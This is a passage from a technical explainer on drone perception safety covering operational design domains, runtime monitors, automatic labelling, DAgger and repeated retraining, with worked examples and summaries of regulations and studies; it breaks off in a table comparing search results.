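Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD with three groups of parameters: the surroundings, such as fog, the aircraft's operation, such as its speed, and its health, such as whether a sensor has failed. Each parameter has a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution that gives how often its values occur. They then sort data by its position relative to these limits. For the delivery drone with its original declared limits (sun at least 10 degrees, visibility at least 100 metres, wind up to 8 metres per second), the categories could look like this:

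| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data well inside the ODD | Sun 40 degrees, visibility 600 metres, wind 3 metres per second |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | The same, with the sun at 10 degrees |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Sun 10 degrees, visibility 100 metres, wind 8 metres per second |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Sun 5 degrees |
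| Inlier | Faulty data that looks normal | Visibility of 600 feet (183 metres) recorded as 600 metres |
| Novelty | Data inside the listed limits that belongs outside because of an unlisted parameter | Nominal conditions with wet leaves on the marker |

Novelties are the most troublesome category, because a coverage check on the listed parameters counts them as ordinary data. The afternoon shadows that caused errors in TaxiNet would have been novelties in an ODD that listed only the time of day and the weather. Corner cases are easy to list but quickly become too numerous to test. Three parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, give eight corners, and 20 parameters give more than a million. Some of these cannot occur. For example, most inland sites never have thick fog in a strong wind.

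### What a simple limit costs

Separate limits on each parameter are easy to read, but they can ground many safe flights. In an earlier example, 10% of deliveries took place in low sun, 4% in fog and 2% in both. Banning flights in low sun would therefore ground 10% of deliveries and banning flights in fog would ground 4%, while banning only the combination would ground 2%.

A region with a hole in it is harder to describe. For the simulated landing aircraft studied by Li and colleagues, sun angles between about 14 and 23 degrees defeated the network in normal light but not in dimmer light. Suppose a delivery drone had the same weakness and its deliveries were spread as follows:

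| Sun's angle | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 degrees | 8% | 7% |
| 14 to 23 degrees | **10% (unsafe)** | 5% |
| Above 23 degrees | 50% | 20% |

Every sun angle is safe in some light, and both levels of light are safe at some sun angles. Recording a separate safe range for each parameter would therefore permit every delivery, including the 10% that are unsafe. Requiring a sun angle of at least 23 degrees is safe but grounds 30% of deliveries, two thirds of them needlessly. At 100,000 deliveries a year, that is 20,000 safe deliveries lost. Banning only sun angles from 14 to 23 degrees reduces that loss to 5,000, and a rule that also accounts for the light eliminates the loss.

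The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows for such rules. Its definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, states that the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

Software can use test results to derive rules that combine several conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car with decision trees, which repeatedly split the simulated runs at whichever value best separates good results from bad ones. The resulting rules combine vehicle lighting, fog, the sun's angle, speed and rain. For instance, one set of lighting, fog and sun conditions is inside the ODD only at speeds up to 43.79 kilometres per hour.

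An engineer has to check the published rules, because two of them contradict each other. Under the same lighting, fog and sun conditions, another rule puts speeds above 56.64 kilometres per hour back inside the ODD if there is little rain, so a car at 60 kilometres per hour in light rain is both inside and outside it. The limits are also less precise than they look, because a tree places each one somewhere between two simulated runs.

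### Planning which data to collect

Engineers find gaps in the training data by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data in each. Suppose the developer of the delivery drone has 20,000 real images from 1,000 landings:

| Conditions | Share of deliveries | Landings recorded | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, clear air | 88% | 923 | 18,460 |
| Low sun, clear air | 8% | 60 | 1,200 |
| High sun, fog | 2% | 15 | 300 |
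| Low sun, fog | 2% | 2 | 40 |

If the recorded landings had matched the mix of conditions in deliveries, 20 of them would have taken place in low sun and fog. Only two did, perhaps because the test team preferred to fly in good weather. The 40 images also contain less information than 40 images from separate landings would, because the 20 images from each landing show the same pad under the same sun.

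A simulator with adjustable light can fill much of this gap by rendering thousands of exactly labeled images with different sun angles, fog densities and pads. However, it may render glare in fog incorrectly, and those are the conditions in which the network fails. The plan therefore also needs matched photographs of real pads in fog. A person can take some of these with a camera on a pole.

Real flights are necessary where the simulator lacks the relevant physics, such as air currents near a wall or the weakening of a motor as the battery drains. They are also necessary for checking the finished system, and the weather limits how quickly the team can fly them. If a site has 15 suitable foggy mornings a year and the team can fly six landings on each, it collects 90 landings a year. By the rule of three, 60 landings without a failure would show that fewer than 5% fail, and the team can fly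 those in one season. Showing that fewer than 1% fail takes 300 such landings, or more than three years at that site. The developer could use four sites at once, or exclude low sun and fog from the ODD until it has the evidence.

Finer cells quickly make real flights impractical. Five bands each for sun, visibility and wind give 125 cells, and 300 landings per cell add up to 37,500. At 7.5 seconds per landing, a simulator finishes these in a little over three days. Real flights of ten minutes each would take 6,250 hours. A sensible plan covers all the cells in simulation and reserves real flights for cells near the boundary and cells where earlier paired flights showed the simulator to be unreliable.

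### What regulators ask about operating conditions

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must establish a model's limits and show that these do not introduce unacceptable risks, even if the model is highly accurate.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning sets specific objectives for this, several of which Torens and colleagues quote. The developer should define the operational domain of the whole system and record its limitations. The developer should also define the parameters of the learned component's ODD and trace them to those of the operational domain. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution, and should warn users of unsafe conditions in time for them to act. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA requires these definitions but doesn't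 tell developers how to arrive at them. Simulation-based search is one way to do that.

The guidance is due to become formal specifications, and EASA has proposed detailed ones for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the consultation covered crewed and uncrewed aviation, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards those area-specific requirements in September 2026.

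SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly developing an industry standard to go with the rules, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, with a closing date in mid-September (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration set June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Kaakai and colleagues intended their data categories as reference terms for this standard, so developers should check them against its final text. EUROCAE also lists a target of June 2027 for supporting information and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning. The analysis matters for drones whose controllers learned by trial and error.

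In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would keep drones that fly beyond the operator's sight at or below 400 feet and require them to start from access-controlled sites with approved boundaries (Inside Unmanned Systems, *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). These limits concern where a drone flies, and would not by themselves keep the delivery drone out of a foggy sunrise. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, shortly before its deadline. The FAA's separate 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan, not a rule, and favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first.

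European operators whose flights carry more than minimal risk commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). They rate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines how much evidence they need for each safety objective. One objective is that the environmental conditions for safe operation are defined, measurable and adhered to. The limit on low sun and fog provides the definition, but the operator also needs a way to measure visibility at the pad.

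A learned component can also undermine an assumption in the risk assessment. Torens and colleagues give the example of an operator who claims a low ground risk because no uninvolved people are at the landing site. If the operator relies on a network to check that the site is clear and the network misses someone, the claim is false.

### Simulation as evidence for a regulator

Aviation authorities already accept some simulated evidence. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes certification by analysis, in which virtual assessments replace some physical tests. Under SORA, operators can use simulation to show that their emergency procedures work if they show the simulation is valid for that purpose.

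That condition is hard to meet for a camera-based drone. A developer who wants credit for 37,500 simulated landings has to show, using the paired flights described earlier, that the simulator predicts real failures in the same cells. If one in 13 landings that succeed in simulation fails in reality, running more simulated landings cannot correct that error. Simulated counterexamples need less supporting evidence when the developer uses them only to narrow the ODD.

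### Monitors that check the operating conditions

A runtime monitor applies the written limits during flight. The monitor built by Torens and colleagues has two parts. One compares altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the ODD. The other compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, contrast and number of edges with those of the training images. If either part finds a violation, a switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy.

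The team tested the system on 12 flights at a German airfield, with mannequins standing in for people on all but the first. They planned six of the flights outside the network's ODD, for example at an altitude of 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand:

| | All images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people found | 51% | 87% |
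| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The detector therefore performs much better when images from outside the ODD are discarded. However, these figures only measure the detector's performance, so they do not show how many images the monitor discards that the network would have handled well. They also do not show whether 50 metres is a better limit than 45 or 60, because the team chose the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, and several flights were far outside them.

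Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the people. Using three successive images would reduce this to 0.2% if the misses were independent, but a person lying in shadow is likely to be missed in all three, so the actual reduction is smaller.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and contrast stayed about the same, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A monitor would have caught the fault immediately if it checked edges, but would have missed it if it checked only the other three measures.

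Limits on single measures can also miss unusual combinations, just as separate limits on sun and fog can. Torens and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how measures vary together. For two measures that lie *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of *r*, the distance *D* satisfies

*D*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*) / (1 − *r*²)

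Suppose contrast and edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6. One that is 1.5 above average in contrast and 1.5 below in edges has a distance of 4.7, even though neither value is unusual by itself. A cutoff of 3 would accept the first image and reject the second.

A lower cutoff lets fewer bad images through but makes the network unavailable more often. Near the limit, the monitor can also switch the network off and on repeatedly. The delivery drone could avoid this by stopping its descent when measured visibility falls below 250 metres and resuming only when it rises above 300 metres. The response to an alarm must also be safe. Too many aborted landings, for example, could leave the drone short of battery. In the German tests, the monitor showed its warnings to a person on the ground and was not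 connected to the autopilot.

### A monitor for hesitation

A monitor can also check the drone's behaviour instead of its surroundings. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* presents Superialist, which detects when a PX4 drone repeatedly switches between routes around an obstacle. Its only input is the heading that the obstacle-avoidance software commands. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained on five-second stretches of uneventful flight. The autoencoder reconstructs erratic headings less accurately than steady ones, so a large reconstruction error indicates this switching. The monitor averages the error over four overlapping stretches, which together span 12.5 seconds, to avoid raising an alarm at every normal turn.

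The researchers tested it on two sets of simulated flights past difficult obstacles, which three of them had labelled by hand as safe or unsafe:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Average time from first alarm to within 1 metre of an obstacle | 50 seconds | 42 seconds |

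The warning times are generous, but the alarms would be less useful in ordinary service, where danger is rarer. Suppose one flight in 100 is unsafe and the rates from the second set still apply. In 10,000 flights, the monitor would raise 87 justified alarms and about 1,030 false ones, so 92% of alarms would be false. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because the flights used to measure those rates were deliberately difficult. In the uneventful flights used for training, only 39 of 17,191 stretches exceeded the alarm threshold.

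A better autoencoder would hardly help identify unsafe flights. Superialist already detected hesitation well, finding 84% of the hesitant flights in the first set and 93% in the second. But 16 of the 32 hesitant flights in the first set, and 43 of the 166 in the second, ended safely because the drone eventually found a good path. Also, 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second showed no significant hesitation.

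The delivery drone's landing failure would probably be of this confident kind. If glare shifts the network's estimate by a constant half metre, the drone flies smoothly to the wrong place. The 12.5-second average is also too slow to catch an error that begins a few seconds before touchdown. The PX4 study covers hand-written avoidance software and stationary boxes in simulation, so it offers no direct evidence about camera-guided landings.

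### Conditions the drone cannot sense

Runtime monitors can check only what the drone can measure, which is a bigger problem for some limits than for others. An ODD might exclude wet leaves on the marker, for example, but no standard sensor detects them. Novelties are harder still, because nobody has listed the conditions to check.

Some conditions need no sensor of their own. The delivery drone can calculate the sun's height from its clock and position. Torens and colleagues calculate height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's satellite-derived altitude. This depends on an accurate map, and would give the wrong clearance above a container added since the map was made.

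Others have measurable effects. In fog, the difference in brightness between the black and white parts of a marker shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−3.9*d*/*V*), where *d* is the camera's distance from the marker and *V* is the visibility. At 20 metres, 68% of the difference remains if visibility is 200 metres, and 73% if it is 250 metres. The drone would have to measure brightness very precisely to tell these apart. At 60 metres, the figures are 31% and 39%, which are easier to distinguish, but the marker is much smaller in the image. Glare or a dirty marker would also reduce the difference, so the drone would underestimate the visibility and abort, which is the safer mistake.

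A monitor can also compare the network's estimate with an independent measurement, which can reveal an error whatever its cause. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how accurate the second measurement is. A satellite position accurate to 2 metres would reveal an estimate that was 5 metres wrong, but not the 0.4-metre error that made the drone hit the courtyard wall. Comparing successive images with the drone's measured motion detects sudden jumps but misses a steady offset. A second camera of the same type may be affected by the same glare.

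If the drone can neither measure a condition nor detect its effects, the operating limit has to exclude every situation in which the condition might occur. For example, the dispatcher cannot apply the limit on low sun with fog without a measurement of visibility at the pad. The drone can calculate when the sun is low, so the safe alternative is to ban all deliveries at those times. In the earlier example, the operator would then lose 10% of its deliveries instead of 2%, so a reliable way to measure fog would save 8% of all deliveries.

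## Automatic labels and retraining on the failures found

The delivery drone's developer can try to retrain the network so that it also works in fog at sunrise, instead of grounding the drone whenever the sun is low. The failed landings supply images, but each image needs a label giving the pad's true position. A person takes about 26 seconds to draw one box around an object, according to earlier measurements cited in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, labelling 20 images from each of 500 failed landings would take 72 hours. Automatic labels avoid most of this work, but some are much more reliable than others.

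### Sources of automatic labels

In rough order of reliability, the main sources are:

| Source | What can make the label wrong |
|---|---|
| Simulator that holds the true positions | Errors in the scene's geometry or the camera settings |
| Expert controller that receives the true state | Poor flying by the expert, or manoeuvres it never performs |
| Second sensor | Misalignment, delay, and objects that only one sensor detects |
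| Larger model run after the flight | Missed objects and false detections, especially in unusual views |
| The deployed model itself | The same errors that made the flight fail |

The order can vary, since a precise second sensor may be better than a clumsy expert. It also matters whether the label errors are random or systematic. A network trained on thousands of labels that scatter by 20 centimetres around the pad's true position mostly averages the scatter out. But if the labels place the pad 40 centimetres too far east whenever there is fog, the network learns that error, and more images do not help.

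A simulator's labels are exact for the scene it renders, so errors come from the set-up. If the simulated camera's angle differs by one degree from the real one, a network trained on its images will misplace the landing pad by 35 centimetres from a height of 20 metres. A simulator can also record automatically whether a flight succeeded. In *FAR* (2026), a study of a robot arm that retries failed tasks, the simulator records whether each simulated attempt succeeded, but a person has to judge the real arm's attempts.

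An expert controller labels an image with a command, such as "move left at 0.5 metres per second". The expert can compute a good command because the simulator gives it the drone's true state, which the network has to infer from the image. But the network cannot learn a manoeuvre that the expert never performs. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose expert controller turned to avoid obstacles but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. After two failed attempts to improve the network that imitated this expert, the AI research system running the experiments added a sidestep and braking to the expert. The same network, retrained on the new demonstrations, became the best in the study.

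An expert can also have too much information. Even when fog hides the pad completely, the expert commands a move towards it. The network then receives many nearly identical grey images with different commands and can only learn their average, which does not guide the drone to any particular pad.

A second sensor can label real images. For example, the delivery drone could carry a precise satellite receiver and land on pads whose positions the developer has surveyed. The two sensors must be synchronised as well as spatially aligned, because a delay of 0.1 seconds at 2 metres per second shifts every label by 20 centimetres. *LRDDv3* (2026), a collection of images of distant drones, transferred labels from a colour camera to a thermal camera beside it and then reviewed them by hand.

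*Drones as Annotators* (2026) measures how much accuracy detectors lose when they are trained on automatic labels instead of manual ones. The researchers used a drone's view from above to label lidar data recorded on the ground, then trained two detectors on these labels. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding every object and penalises false detections. The detectors scored 79.1% and 80.3%, compared with 85.8% and 86.4% when trained on manual labels.

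The deployed model's output is the easiest label to obtain but the least useful one here, because the images come from flights in which that output was wrong. Retraining on it can reinforce the error. For a similar reason, Panev and colleagues did not label their images with existing vehicle detectors, which may have inherited biases from their own training data.

### Model-made labels on aerial images

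A model that runs after the flight can be much larger than one that has to fit on the drone. Panev and colleagues used two general-purpose models, Moondream 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to draw boxes around vehicles in images taken from directly above. They merged overlapping boxes, and a person then accepted or rejected each one:

| Images | Boxes proposed | Boxes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| City (Miami) | 14,974 | 9,741 (65%) |
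| Industrial area (Los Angeles) | 8,482 | 4,101 (48%) |
| Desert (Phoenix) | 1,429 | 982 (69%) |
| Computer-generated scenes | 53,885 | 31,519 (58%) |

Although the reviewer rejected between 31% and 52% of the boxes on real images, the models saved a lot of time. Checking a box takes about one second, so checking all the boxes in the industrial images would take 2.4 hours, whereas drawing the 4,101 correct ones would take almost 30 hours.

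The acceptance rates do not count the vehicles that both models missed. The reviewer only accepted or rejected boxes, so those vehicles stayed unlabelled, and a detector trained on the images learns to treat them as background. The missed vehicles are probably the hardest to see, and good labels for them would be the most useful. Newer models may do better than these two.

Automatic labeling has had mixed results in other studies too. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) tried the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that outlines objects. SAM often failed to outline the vehicles in drone footage, so the study used hand-drawn boxes for training instead. *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (Tran, 2026) used the newer SAM3 to outline small drones in photographs. SAM3 often missed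 propellers and landing gear when applied to a whole image, so Tran's program cuts out the area around each detection, enlarges it, and runs SAM3 again. This recovers the missed details and removes some false detections.

SAM3 also tends to report too many objects in crowded scenes. In *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a study of people inside buildings, SAM3 found 88% to 98% of the people, depending on the scene. But in the most crowded scene it drew 3,596 outlines for 2,128 people, and only 52% of the outlines were correct. The outlines are still a good starting point for manual correction, since deleting a false outline is easier than noticing a missing one.

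Makers of drone datasets still rely on people to label images. For the colour images in *LRDDv3*, a detector proposed bounding boxes and people corrected them. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a collection of images of drones taken from other drones, used only hand-drawn boxes and took each drone's identity from the flight logs.

### DAgger: labelling the situations the network reaches

A network that imitates an expert learns only from situations the expert gets into. If the expert always descends straight onto the landing pad, nearly every training image shows the pad near the centre. When the network makes a mistake and the drone drifts 2 metres to one side, the pad appears near the edge of the image. Few training images show it there, so the network is more likely to make another mistake. This helps explain why Lee's forest-flying network did well on recorded flights but failed when it flew the drone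 itself.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how the errors of a network trained to imitate an expert grow with the length of a flight. Suppose a flight consists of *T* commands, and the network gives a wrong command with probability *ε* in a situation the expert would reach. In the worst case, one mistake takes the drone somewhere so unfamiliar that all its later commands are wrong too. The expected number of wrong commands can then grow with the square of the flight's length, up to *T*²*ε*.

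Suppose the delivery drone receives five commands per second during a one-minute flight, or 300 in total, and *ε* is 0.1%. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would receive 0.3 wrong commands per flight on average. If it never recovered from a mistake, the probability that command *t* is wrong would be 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵗ, and adding these probabilities gives about 41 wrong commands per flight. For a two-minute flight, the total is about 149, or 3.6 times as many.

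Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert flies, and the network trains on the recorded images and commands.
2. The network flies. At each moment, the expert computes the command it would have given, but does not steer.
3. The developer adds these images and commands to all the earlier data and trains a new network on the whole set.
4. The developer repeats the second and third steps, then keeps the network that does best on separate validation flights.

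The training set therefore includes the situations that the network's own steering leads to, along with the expert's corrections. The expert can also steer part of the time in early rounds, because a poor network may otherwise spend whole flights in situations that a better one would never reach.

With DAgger, the limit on the additional cost is roughly *uTε*, plus a constant. Here *u* is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and *ε* is the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches. If the expert needs five commands to recover and *ε* is again 0.1%, the first term is 5 × 300 × 0.001 = 1.5. Doubling the length of the flight only doubles this term. However, *ε* may be higher than before because the network has to handle more varied situations. The guarantee also depends on the expert's ability to recover. If one wrong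 command puts the drone into a wall, *u* can be as large as the number of commands left in the flight.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, programs trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Programs trained with DAgger learned to get free of the obstacles.

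The delivery drone's developer can use the same idea, even though its network estimates a position instead of giving commands. The simulator can label any image with the pad's position, so the developer only needs to let the network guide simulated landings and save the images from wherever its errors take the drone. However, corrections do not guarantee good flying. Lee trained the later versions of the forest network with them, and most missions still ended in a crash unless the safety program intervened.

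### Performance-Guided Refinement in FalconGym 2.0

Performance-Guided Refinement concentrates training on the courses and weather conditions where the current network does badly, whereas DAgger does not determine which ones the drone should train in. Miao, Yuceel and colleagues used the method to train drones to fly through a series of gates (*Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting*, 2025).

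The team built the simulator, FalconGym 2.0, by applying Gaussian splatting to a three-minute video of the flying area. A program can add, move, turn, resize or recolour a gate in about 0.004 seconds, so it can generate as many tracks as training requires. The variety of tracks addressed a weakness of an earlier network, which had memorised one route and continued to fly it when the team deleted all the gates from the scene.

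The new design divides the work between two networks to make such memorising harder. A perception network produces a mask, an image in which gate pixels are white and everything else is black. A control network receives only the mask and its own recent commands. The labels for both networks are automatic. Since the simulator holds each gate's position and dimensions, a program can project the gate onto the camera image and mark the pixels between its inner and outer edges as white. An expert controller with access to the true state supplies the commands used as labels for the control network.

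The aim is to make the network's worst performance as good as possible:

min over *θ* of max over *g* in *G* of E[*L*(*τ*; *g*)]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *g* for a track, *G* for the set of permitted tracks, *τ* for a flight and E for the average over flights. The loss *L* is 1 if the drone collides or runs out of time. If it passes through the gate, the loss is proportional to its distance from the gate's centre.

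Each training track has only two gates, because a longer course is a series of such pairs. Three coordinates and a heading describe each gate, so each track has eight numbers. Finding the worst track exactly is infeasible, so the team divided the possible tracks into a grid. For a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, the grid has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 cells for each gate and 144² = 20,736 for the pair.

In the first round, the program drew about five tracks per cell, roughly 100,000 in total. It discarded tracks that the expert could not fly and those where the second gate would be out of view as the aircraft passed through the first. The expert flew the remaining tracks, and the networks trained on the recordings. The trained networks then flew a fixed set of validation tracks. If *ℓᵢ* is their average loss in cell *i* and there are *M* cells, the share of the next round's tracks drawn from that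 cell is

*wᵢ* = 0.95 × *ℓᵢ* / (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₘ) + 0.05 / *M*

With only four cells and losses of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the shares would be 1.25%, 10.75%, 29.75% and 58.25%. The uniform 5% is meant to keep training from concentrating on a few hard cells, but in a round of 100,000 tracks, a cell with no loss would receive only 0.24 new tracks on average. The team ran three rounds and kept all earlier recordings in the training set.

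This procedure only approximates the stated objective, because it samples bad cells more often instead of looking for the single worst track. It may also waste data on cells where training cannot help. In the TaxiNet study, for example, extra images of the runway crossing did not stop the aircraft from straying there. The expert also flies all the training tracks, so the networks do not get the off-course images that DAgger would collect. The networks' own flights only determine which tracks the expert flies next.

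### Results with simulated and real aircraft

Miao and colleagues compared the refined networks with networks trained on tracks drawn evenly from the grid. The table gives the average distance from the gate's centre in centimetres, with the expert's result for comparison:

| Test track | Even sampling | Refined | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fixed-wing, sharp turns | 47 | 19 | 15 |
| Simulated fixed-wing, random gates | 33 | 21 | 8 |
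| Simulated fixed-wing, moving gate | 47 | 15 | 14 |
| Simulated quadrotor, left turn | 11.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Simulated quadrotor, random gates | 11.4 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Simulated quadrotor, moving gate | 24.1 | 20.7 | 2.0 |
| Real quadrotor, left turn | 21.4 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Real quadrotor, random gates | 16.2 | 17.1 | 5.9 |
| Real quadrotor, moving gate (sideways tracking only) | 16.8 | 12.7 | 7.4 |

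With both methods, the drones passed every gate in simulation, so refinement could not improve the success rate there. But it did leave more room for error. The fixed-wing aircraft had to pass within 80 centimetres of a gate's centre, and on the track with sharp turns, refinement increased the average distance to that limit from 33 to 61 centimetres. The networks with even sampling trained on 300,000 tracks, and refinement used the same amount of data if its later rounds were as large as the first.

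A wider margin helps when conditions change. When the team shifted the gates at random by increasing amounts, every method's success rate fell, but the refined fixed-wing network's fell less than that of the network trained with even sampling. Networks trained with even sampling alone passed every gate on new fixed-wing tracks, so refinement was not needed to fly new tracks. Two earlier methods, each trained on a single track, passed at most half of the gates on new fixed-wing tracks.

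The quadrotor gained less. Miao and colleagues suggest this was because the refinement applied only to perception and the grid was much coarser, with 1,296 cells. The real drone's computer could not run two networks fast enough, so a conventional controller steered towards the centre of the nearest gate in the mask.

Miao and colleagues report that the refined network succeeded at 69 of 70 gates on the real quadrotor. In ten of the 70 trials, the drone only followed a moving gate sideways. In the other 60, which were attempts to fly through a gate, the refined network succeeded 59 times and the network with even sampling 57 times. If both were equally reliable, a result at least this favourable to refinement would occur by chance about 31% of the time. On the track with random gates, the refined network was slightly less accurate.

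The failures on the real drone had two main causes. The perception network mistook a ladder in the background for a gate, and the drone received only eight commands per second, so at 1 metre per second it moved 12.5 centimetres between commands. The training varied only the positions and headings of the gates, so further rounds would not have targeted either problem.

The experiment therefore shows wider margins after three rounds, within limits that people had set. Miao and colleagues report only the final networks, so we cannot tell how much each round contributed or whether a fourth would have helped.

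### Whether gains continue over several rounds

Panev and colleagues ran a single round of testing and retraining on vehicle detectors for aerial images. They tested nine combinations of detector and training set on 5,453 computer-generated images. All nine did badly on city scenes and seven on industrial ones. For each detector, the team then added about 2,000 real images of each weak scene type to the training set, and average precision rose by 0.9 to 13.4 percentage points.

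Adding the same number of random images often made two of the three detector types worse, but some of those images were ordinary photographs not taken from the air, so this was a weak baseline. The researchers measured the gains on the same generated images that had revealed the weaknesses, so the improvement on new, real images could be smaller.

The evidence on repeated rounds of retraining comes from robots other than drones. *F4R* (2026) reconstructs a robot arm's real failures in simulation, trains on them and redeploys the arm. On a bowl-stacking task, its success rate rose from 30% to 80% in the first round, then to 90% and 95%. Each of the last two rounds halved the failure rate, but all the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 attempts. If so, the last gain was one additional success.

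The longest series is from He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They trained a small network to predict which situations would lead to failure, then used its predictions to collect more data from those situations. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to stack cubes and insert pegs while random forces pushed it. They compared this guided collection with random collection, using about 25,000 test runs per task after each round:

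| Round | Failure rate, guided | Failure rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.84% | 5.84% |
| 1 | 3.97% | 5.32% |
| 3 | 3.25% | 4.35% |
| 6 | 3.01% | 3.58% |
| 10 | 2.49% | 3.27% |
| 12 | 2.34% | 3.36% |
| 17 | 2.08% | Not run |

Guided collection achieved half of its total improvement in the first round and the other half over the next 16. After three rounds, it was already slightly better than random collection at its best. Random collection stopped improving after the tenth round, and the small rise after that could be chance. Results also differed between the tasks, which the average doesn't show. With random data, the arm became almost as good at stacking cubes as with guided data, but its failure rate at inserting pegs stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% from the sixth round onwards.

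Random collection finds fewer failures as the system improves. In 1,000 random runs, a failure rate of 5.84% gives about 58 failures to learn from, but a rate of 0.1% gives about one. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) takes its title from this scarcity of dangerous events. Guided collection delays the problem, but its gains also shrank over the rounds.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated four-legged robot. With guided data, failures fell from 3.58 to 2.48 per 10,000 runs in three rounds, then barely changed over the next three. With random data, they rose to 3.89 after three rounds. The two versions also used different training settings, so the choice of data may not explain the whole difference. The team achieved a larger improvement, to 1.47, without any retraining, by changing the rule for when the retrained network takes over from the original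 one.

That rule matters because retraining on failures can make a network worse elsewhere. TaxiNet's success rate, for example, fell after further training on images of the runway crossing. In two tests by He and colleagues, with simulated robot arms that follow written instructions, the retrained network failed more often than the original, in 2.13% of runs compared with 1.87%, and in 16.3% compared with 14.4%. They therefore kept both networks and used the retrained one only in situations predicted to be risky, which reduced the failure rates to 1.40% and 13.3%. In the second test, this fixed 19 failures and caused eight new ones. However, both tests predicted the risk using exact information from the simulator that a real drone would not have.

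A small experiment by He and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. They trained a simple network to sort points on a plane according to a general rule with ten local exceptions. They compared two training sets of the same size, with the same share of exceptional points. The first covered one exception and a wide range of ordinary cases, while the second covered all ten exceptions but a narrow range of ordinary cases. On the nine exceptions missing from the first set, the network scored 45% after training on the first set and 77% after training on the second. On ordinary cases, it scored 92% and 71%, respectively. A developer who adds varied failures to the training data therefore also needs to keep enough varied ordinary flights.

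### Measuring the retrained version

If a retrained drone still fails the scenarios that its earlier version failed, the repair has not worked. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it has, partly because chance alone can produce that result. Suppose each of 1,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of failing in any one run. A first test finds about 50 failures. If the developer flies those 50 scenarios again with the same, unimproved software, 47 or 48 would succeed, on average.

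The new network has also trained on those failures, so it may have memorized the particular images without learning to cope with fog and glare in general. New images from the same conditions would reveal this, but not whether the network now fails in other conditions. The ANYbotics comparison had a related problem, because the search had tailored its tests to the older program.

To compare the retrained version fairly with the old one, the developer runs a new search with the same algorithm, ranges and number of flights, using no information from the old search. A surrogate model fitted to the old version, for example, would direct the search to the old weak spots and away from new ones. A shorter search finds fewer failures even if the software is no better. If 4% of randomly chosen landings fail, 1,000 landings contain about 40 failures and 250 contain about 10.

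A guided search also depends on luck, so the developer should repeat it on both versions with different random seeds. Suppose five searches of 200 landings each give these numbers of failures:

| Version | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 | Search 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 31 | 24 | 38 | 27 | 35 |
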